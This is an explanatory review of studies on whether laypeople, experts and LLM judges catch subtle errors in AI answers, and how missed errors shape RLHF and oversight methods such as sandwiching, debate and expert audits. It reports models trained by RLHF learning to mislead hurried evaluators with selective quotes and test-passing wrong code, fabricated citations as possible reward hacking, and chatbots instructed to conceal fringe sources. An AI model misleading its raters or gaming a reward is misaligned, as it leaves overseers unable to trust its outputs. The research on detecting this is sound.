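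Part of the problem was the question the judges were asked. When Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, the graduates' figure for one minor error rose to 63%, while the crowd's reached only 54%. For short answers with major errors, the correct answer still won only 51% of the time with the crowd, compared with 81% with the graduates.

The last two rows of the table separate the effect of style from that of accuracy. Crowd workers preferred a full-length answer with major errors to a correct one half as long. The LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1 (both from 2023), were good at telling correct answers from wrong ones when both were well written, and outperformed people at it. But unlike the graduates, they preferred fluent answers with major errors to correct answers in bad grammar, and did worse on this test than either group of people.

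None of this required specialist knowledge, since anyone can look up, for example, whether ten cups of coffee a day is good for stress. The graduates may have done better because of their education, or because they worked as a dedicated and better-paid team. The graduates took about two minutes per comparison. The crowd workers had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering, but the time they spent isn't reported. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of care and general education than about those of domain knowledge.

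### Patients' questions and physicians' verdicts

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from a website where doctors reply and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers used these judgments to label 56% of the answers high-accuracy and 44% low-accuracy. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

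One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema. The doctor said no, because this condition is air trapped under the skin, usually from a collapsed lung, and a drainage tube treats it. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Surgeons do use lung reduction for emphysema, a different disease with a similar name, and the answer sounds suitably cautious, so a layperson has little reason to doubt it.

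About 300 people took part in three experiments. The main ratings come from the 96 who judged answers without being told who had written them:

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |

If a verdict of "not valid" counts as flagging an error, these laypeople flagged about 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers (their detection rate) and about 5% of the high-accuracy ones (their false-alarm rate). They rejected doctors' answers more often than either kind of AI answer. Style probably contributed, because some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors, and readers said the AI answers were easier to understand.

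However, the 13% detection rate may understate how well the laypeople judged the answers. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so the group includes answers that no physician rejected. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers, and some labelled low-accuracy might have passed a blind review. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness, while six others who did not know it found no significant difference.

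The stated source also influenced laypeople, though less. They found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when these were labeled "Doctor", but the label made no significant difference for low-accuracy AI answers.

The physicians' judgments served as the answer key, so the study can't measure how often physicians detect errors. The two groups also answered different questions, with physicians judging accuracy and laypeople judging validity and trust. The study used GPT-3, which is several generations old. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining ones may not be easier for patients to notice.

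### What a search changes

None of the laypeople in these experiments received sources to check. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested what happens when they do. Their 560 participants each read nine answers to general questions, of which three were true, three contained a minor false statement and three a major one. The researchers assigned people at random to see the answers alone, to see them beside three Google results, or to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot as proof. These are the average accuracy ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate):

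| Group | True | Minor false statement | Major false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between true answers and those with minor errors, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when participants saw results and 0.74 when they searched themselves. Because the participants who got results were randomly chosen, this is good evidence that laypeople miss errors partly because they don't look things up.

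That explains only part of the result, though. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people who had them still rated the minor errors above the midpoint of the scale on average. They either did not read the evidence, did not see the conflict, or thought the difference too small to matter. Participants who said they enjoy hard thinking rated major errors lower than others did but did no better on minor ones, and they were more confident throughout.

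People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings than those who were shown ready-made results. The difference was not statistically significant for minor errors, but there was no sign that searching made anyone less confident. Raters who have opened a source and misunderstood it may be harder to correct than raters who haven't looked at one.

Nahar and colleagues had no expert group and avoided obscure topics. Their participants could settle most questions with a few lines from a web page. It may be harder to tell that way whether an answer has misread a trial.

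### Fringe physics and an untested public

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) make a much sharper version of the claim that laypeople can't see errors that experts can. They built two custom versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1, and gave each ten papers from viXra, an archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They told the models to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

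Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, they gave the ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 and the altered one between 0 and 2. The altered model's answers included the claim that LIGO, the best-known gravitational-wave observatory, had detected real signals but not distortions of spacetime.

No members of the public took part. Collins and colleagues inferred that laypeople would accept the answers because they were fluent and detailed, and added that the non-physicists on their own team could not have told the difference without help. That last claim is hard to take literally, because one of those non-physicists, Collins, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and twice passed for an expert in Turing-style tests. *Catch Me if You Search* suggests that laypeople who searched would do better than those who relied on the answer alone, since any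 encyclopaedia describes gravitational waves as ripples in spacetime.

The errors also differ from subtle misreadings, because the altered models correctly repeated what their unsound sources said. Checking each sentence against the ten papers would not have caught them.

In a smaller test in the same paper, the models were the non-experts. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up a made-up discovery by LIGO, in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merged with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, a fact found in textbooks. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected so heavy a system, which only a specialist familiar with how the instrument works would be likely to know.

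### Whose verdicts LLM judges match

LLM judges can't replace specialists if they miss what laypeople miss. The best comparison of all three groups is on emotional support, where the answers cite no source but training clearly matters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts about personal troubles. Two raters from a university counselling programme, 94 laypeople and two LLM judges assessed the replies for three behaviours: soothing the writer, reframing the situation, and endorsing the writer's account of who or what was to blame. Endorsement is the subtlest of the three, because a warm reply can reinforce a mistaken grievance.

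For this comparison, the answer key was whatever both trained raters agreed on. These are the rates for the laypeople's majority vote:

| Behaviour | Detection rate *s* | False-alarm rate *f* | *s* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

Chi and colleagues emphasise the 60%, which rests on 18 of 30 cases, and describe endorsement as a blind spot. The last column complicates that reading, because laypeople could tell whether a behaviour was present about equally well for all three behaviours. They were less willing to say "yes" to endorsement, which is also the rarest of the three. With a lower threshold, they would have caught more of it and raised more false alarms.

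Laypeople's overall impressions are the bigger worry. GPT-5.6 gave more endorsement when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist. Laypeople could partly see this difference when asked about it, but they rated the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

The LLM judges agreed more with the average trained rating (kappas of 0.63 to 0.72) than with the average lay rating (0.41 to 0.53). But the trained raters agreed with each other on endorsement at only 0.40, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for it. The laypeople also worked from an adapted version of the instructions, which may account for some of their disagreement.

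#### Deeper expertise

LLM judges may agree less with people who know the exact topic of an answer than with counselling students, who know their field in general. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) approached this by having the same graders work on topics they knew to different degrees. Five freelance experts, mostly computer scientists, graded long reports with citations. In one round, four of them used existing questions in or near their area. In another, all five wrote questions on subjects they knew intimately, usually from their own research. For each report, they picked five to eight central claims and checked them against the evidence the report supplied.

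Using largely the same people keeps education, habits and pay roughly constant, which few other studies manage. The questions changed, however, so the two rounds did not cover the same answers. The graders' agreement with the LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed as follows:

| What they compared | Near their area | Their own topic |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| How fully citations supported the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |
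| Share of citations that were supportive | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, and suggest that people who know the literature expect fuller support for a claim. The ten-point fall in agreement on citation support fits this, but it is only slightly larger than its standard error of 8 or 9 points, which is large because the rounds had just 60 and 75 comparisons. Agreement on relevance rose. When the researchers later made sure that the graders and the judge assessed the same claims, the judge was usually more lenient than the graders about citations.

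In another follow-up, graders saw the judge's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it about relevance. They switched to its verdict more often on topics near their area than on their own topics, where they tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. They may have sensibly deferred on the nearby topics because they knew less, or a well-written explanation may have persuaded them.

#### Specialists and judges without laypeople

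Several studies compare LLM judges only with specialists. The judges and specialists chose the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) also found 68% agreement between a GPT-5.5 judge and individual experts when both compared AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other less often. The 68% is based on 50 human verdicts on ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true rate of agreement with experts could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

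Results on clinical answers are mixed. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that GPT-4o could match experts on correctness about as well as experts matched one another, although more detailed instructions did not reliably help. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges generally picked the same best system as the specialists but ranked the others differently. The two judges closest to the specialists, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with them of only 0.467 and 0.267. Wins were also more lopsided under the LLM judges than under the specialists.

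An LLM judge can rank systems correctly by counting the plain mistakes and missing every subtle one, so agreement on which system is best is weak evidence that it catches individual errors. If a judge agrees with 68% of specialists' verdicts, a study also needs a lay group to check whether the judge would agree with laypeople more often. *Style Over Substance* included both groups, and its LLM judges matched neither. GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 with the crowd and 0.09 with the graduates, but 0.51 with Claude-1.

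### Separating the three causes

The studies differ in which cause of the gap they can identify:

| Study | Missing knowledge | Source not opened | Fluent style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | No, the questions were general | No, there were no sources | Yes, length and grammar varied separately from the facts |
| Shekar and colleagues | Probably present, but mixed with style | No | Partly, through the label naming the source |
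| Nahar and colleagues | No, there were no experts | Yes, by random assignment | No |
| Collins and colleagues | Inferred | No | Inferred |
| Chi and colleagues | Probably present, but mixed with style | Does not apply | Suggested by the equal helpfulness ratings |
| Hwang and colleagues | Partly, by moving graders between topics | No, everyone had the evidence | No |

None of these studies isolates subtle misreadings of cited work. Hwang and colleagues come closest because their graders compared claims with the cited evidence, but their score doesn't distinguish an unsupported detail from a reversed finding. They also had no answer key, so a deep expert who disagreed with the judge may have been right or merely strict.

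An experiment that did isolate them would vary the conditions as well as the people. Suppose that experts and non-experts each judged 100 subtle misreadings, mixed with sound statements, and caught these numbers (all invented for illustration):

| Condition | Non-experts | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Answer alone, in plainer and less confident wording | 28 | 52 | 24 |
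| Source open at the right table | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| Source open, with the question "Did this trial have enough heart attacks to compare the groups?" | 65 | 80 | 15 |

In this example, plainer wording mostly helps the non-experts, because they had relied more on style. Opening the source helps everyone but widens the gap, since the experts know how to use the table. The pointed question narrows the gap by supplying the knowledge the non-experts lacked. The gap between experts and non-experts would therefore be 15, 24, 30 or 40 points, depending on how the raters worked.

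Such an experiment would be affordable with non-expert raters but expensive with specialists. To detect a rise from 20% to 35% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, it would need about 140 independent verdicts on flawed statements in each condition. It would need more if each person judged many statements. It would also need a similar number of verdicts on sound statements to show whether the raters had become better at finding errors or only more suspicious.

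## What missed errors do to training and oversight

When a rater misses a misreading, the measured error rate is too low. If a developer also trains a model on that rating, the training rewards the model for the misreading.

### How ratings become a reward

Developers can't pay people to grade every answer a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect ratings for a sample of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters so high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters didn't mark answers down for subtle misreadings, the reward model probably won't either.

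A simple calculation shows when this makes overstatement pay. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the rater doesn't flag it and 0 if the rater does. A sound answer earns 1 − *f* on average, since raters wrongly flag a share *f* of sound answers. An overstated answer earns 1 − *s*, plus a bonus *b* because it sounds more definite. Training favours overstatement when 1 − *s* + *b* is greater than 1 − *f*, which simplifies to

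*b* > *s* − *f*.

The table applies this to two illustrative raters, with a bonus of 0.2:

| Rater | *s* | *f* | Sound answer earns | Overstated answer earns | Overstating pays if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Non-expert | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Experts don't have to catch everything to discourage overstatement. Telling the non-expert to be stricter may not help, though. If *s* rises to 0.5 and *f* to 0.4, the difference is still 0.1.

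It is uncertain whether *b* is positive for scientific claims. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. But in Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues' experiment on generic claims, most participants thought "this study suggests" was a better way to report a finding than a bare claim. Raters like them might give an overstated sentence no bonus.

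The calculation is also simplified. It adds the bonus even to flagged answers. If only unflagged answers received it, as a proportional increase, the thresholds would be 1.25 for the expert and 0.125 for the non-expert. Real raters often compare two answers instead of flagging one, and developers combine their ratings with other training signals. A model may also be unable to identify which of its sentences are overstated. Most importantly, the calculation treats *s* as fixed, but training can lower it by steering the model towards errors that raters don't notice.

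### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by training small language models on two tasks and having people judge the answers the models gave before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

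The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the problem's two easiest tests.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues report how many wrong answers the evaluators approved. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the detection rate:

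| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Detection rate *s*, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They were trying at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

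The trained models' wrong answers were harder to fault. Their arguments were more consistent, and some used selective quotes from the passage. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

These evaluators mainly lacked time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The study had no group of specialists and no group without a time limit, so it shows what training can do to hurried raters, regardless of why they miss errors.

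#### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the original study's training set-up. They examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens during training. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

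They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. This time, accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. With the newer language model but the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone can't explain the original pattern.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters can't check long documents either. That fairly describes many raters, but their paper didn't mention the cuts, and a developer would normally want to fix them. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

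In the calculation above, a reward model without access to the source has an *s* close to *f*, so even a tiny bonus for sounding convincing is enough. Giving it the source raises *s*. The original experiment is therefore best read as showing what can happen when nobody checks the source, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary training.

### Fake citations and post-training

A more recent study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), looked for the same incentive in citations. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any model. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. An invented citation would be an example if the scorer counted sources without looking them up.

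The main analysis used 12 versions of open-weight models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the rest had been through one or more stages of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each version answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under four prompts.

When the prompt asked for at least two citations, post-trained models included a fabricated citation in 73.7% of answers, up from 34.2%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the share much less. In the first three base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because the models stopped citing anything. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the drop doesn't hold for all base models.

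Naboulsi registered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works, where a model would be most likely to invent answers. The prediction failed because fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, where it went from 4.8% to 56.7% of answers. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. A larger analysis with 15 models had an 83% chance and also found no such effect.

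Most of the rise appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and before any training on preferences or rewards. This fits a simpler explanation that Naboulsi acknowledges: post-trained models comply with requests, so a model that can't look up sources will invent them when asked.

Another test showed how a scorer that doesn't check whether citations are real could make the problem worse. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer only on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, so the bonus *b* in this test came almost entirely from citing more.

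#### Errors in the verifier

The automated checks also made serious mistakes. A program first looked up each citation in databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed only those the program had not confirmed. Naboulsi hand-checked 20 citations that the program had marked as real and found that 8 were fabricated.

The judge then reviewed 6,852 citations that the program had accepted and whose status could change the results. It rejected 26.8% as fabricated and couldn't verify another 2.7%. Without this correction, the measured increase in fabrication when post-trained models were asked for citations would have been 25.5 percentage points instead of 39.5, because the program had missed more fabrication under that prompt than under the others.

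The judge was imperfect too. In a sample with many fabricated citations, the judge and the program together caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations they flagged were in fact fabricated. Partway through the run, the judge also became more likely to flag citations as fabricated, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Naboulsi did all the hand-checking alone.

Naboulsi had also planned to count citations of real works for claims they don't support, and described these as a cleaner sign of reward hacking than invented ones. The recorded rate was zero, but the judge was instructed not to assess whether the works supported the claims, so this rate doesn't measure subtle misreadings.

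### Non-experts with AI help

Non-experts who can't catch enough errors alone may be able to with help. An experimental design called *sandwiching* tests this with a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains, a non-expert supervises the model with assistance, and an expert who can reliably evaluate the result provides the standard. The assistance works to the extent that it brings non-experts close to expert performance. Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues published an early test in 2022.

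In that test, people who talked to a model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. Participants may have done well overall just by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy helps little when the model knows nearly everything the person knows.

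Recchia and colleagues therefore chose harder material for their own experiment. They gave 192 people questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, which was right on exactly three. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

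Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, a detection rate of about 0.38. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got the wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. That makes *s* − *f* about 0.2, even after roughly seven minutes per question. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation.

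#### AI-written critiques

Half of these participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but they did not improve significantly more across all questions. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model.

In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

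A useful AI critic would respond to "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks" by asking how many heart attacks the trial recorded. A layperson could then see the problem, but only if the AI asks the question. A critic that objects to everything also raises more false alarms, so the layperson must be able to tell good objections from bad ones. DeepFact's experts did this well, but Huang and colleagues didn't give non-experts the same challenges.

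*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3, when used as critics, caught few errors that people could find with high-school mathematics and Wikipedia. The models' explanations were also unreliable. Current models are far more capable, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

#### Debate before a non-expert judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent looks for its weak points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements, one true and one false. One pair concerned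 whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research.

The human judges were not specialists, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Some read a debate, while others questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. LLM judges read debates too, and the table includes results for three that the researchers hadn't told what to believe:

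| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by majority vote | Debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gains for people are statistically significant, but the starting points were below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages for individual debate judges imply about 92 people, and with so few, a final accuracy of 57.6% could still be due to chance. The better result for groups isn't independent confirmation, because Carro and colleagues calculated it from individual judgments in the same experiments. Among the LLM judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's change was significant.

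A debate also starts from a dispute somebody has already identified, so in a long report one of the models would first have to flag the sentence about heart attacks as questionable. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both debaters treat "no significant difference" as "no effect", the one assigned to attack the sentence may never mention the small number of heart attacks.

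### Requiring quoted passages

Requiring an AI to quote its source makes its answers easier to check. A rater needs no training to notice that an answer gives "14 mmHg" where the quotation has "4 mmHg", or that a quotation comes from a knee surgery paper when the question is about something else. Quotations probably help non-experts a great deal with these errors.

A quotation can make a misreading more convincing when the quoted words need interpretation. For example, "There was no significant difference in heart attacks" seems to confirm that the drug doesn't prevent them, and the quotation is accurate and comes from the right table. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem, in which fragments chosen from the passage misled even evaluators who tried to check them.

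An accurate quotation may also be too short. In the guideline study *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but most of its quotations supported only part of the claim. Training a model to attach accurate quotations would reward something it already does well. A better rule would also require quoting the passages that limit the claim, such as the one giving the number of events in the trial, but someone would have to know which passages those are.

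### Where to spend expert time

Experts could check a small sample of answers while non-experts rate the rest. Suppose, as in the calculation above, that *b* is 0.2 and a non-expert rates every answer. An expert also audits one answer in 50, chosen at random, and an expert's flag costs the answer an extra penalty *L*. The average rewards are then

- 0.9 − 0.02 × 0.1 × *L* for a sound answer, and
- 1.0 − 0.02 × 0.6 × *L* for an overstated one.

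Training stops rewarding overstatement once the penalty *L* is greater than 10 points, so a small amount of expert time can have a large effect if the penalty is high enough. A high penalty also makes training noisier, because an expert's false alarm would take the same number of points from a sound answer. And it doesn't discourage errors that experts flag no more often than sound statements.

People don't always use sampled checks well. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test and later decided that checking a subset was more achievable. They then looked for extreme cases, such as full marks, zero marks or unusual answers. That approach may suit exam grading, but it is less suited to finding subtle misreadings, which usually look like ordinary answers.

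Experts could instead check the claims that an AI verifier disputes, as in DeepFact. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are misreadings, and the verifier disputes 100 claims, including 20 of the misreadings. An expert who catches 60% of errors would find 12 by checking the disputed claims, but only 3 by checking 100 claims at random. The other 30 misreadings would be among the 900 undisputed claims. Spending part of the expert's time on a random sample of those claims would find few errors per hour, but without it these misreadings would go undetected.

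### Can training do without lay raters?

The gap between experts and non-experts arguably matters less than it seems. DeepFact showed that experts miss many errors even in their own specialties, so their ratings are not a gold standard. Models also often judge better than hurried people do. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 alone outscored the people it was helping. The three LLM judges in the debate table were right about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, although a small open model in the same study was right only 72% of the time. A developer can also reward a model for claims that match their sources, which requires no lay opinion.

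Much of this is right. Experts still provide a better training signal if their *s* − *f* is larger, but for invented citations, wrong papers and wrong numbers, a good automated check should beat a layperson who has three minutes. Evidence from Wen and colleagues' study and from its critics supports this, since models did better when the reward depended on the right answer or when the reward model had access to the source.

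However, such a reward is only as reliable as its checker. Naboulsi's verifier had direct access to citation databases and still accepted many fabricated references, even though checking whether a work exists is much easier than checking whether it supports a claim. The greater danger is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. A judge that is accurate on average can still miss nearly all of the particular errors the model tends to make.

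There is little direct evidence on whether LLM judges share errors. Kamoi and colleagues found that neither majority votes nor combining several models improved error detection. Shared errors would produce that result, but weak judges could also explain it. A more recent clue comes from Carro and colleagues, who set up panels of LLM judges, instructed some to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and then let them discuss the debate.

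In seven-judge panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of the identical panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Using different models therefore seems to help. But the researchers assigned the false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often different models make the same mistake on their own. The six-model vote in Leung and colleagues' citation study doesn't measure this either, because nobody tested how many misreadings all six had accepted.

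Training against a judge that misses subtle misreadings would also leave errors that are harder to detect. Suppose a model's answers contain 80 plain errors and 20 subtle misreadings per 1,000 claims, and the judge catches 90% of the plain errors and none of the misreadings, with no false alarms. If training removes 90% of the plain errors and none of the misreadings, the number of flagged claims falls by 90%, from 72 to about 7. The true number of errors falls by only 72%, from 100 to 28, and 20 of those 28 are misreadings that the judge can't detect.
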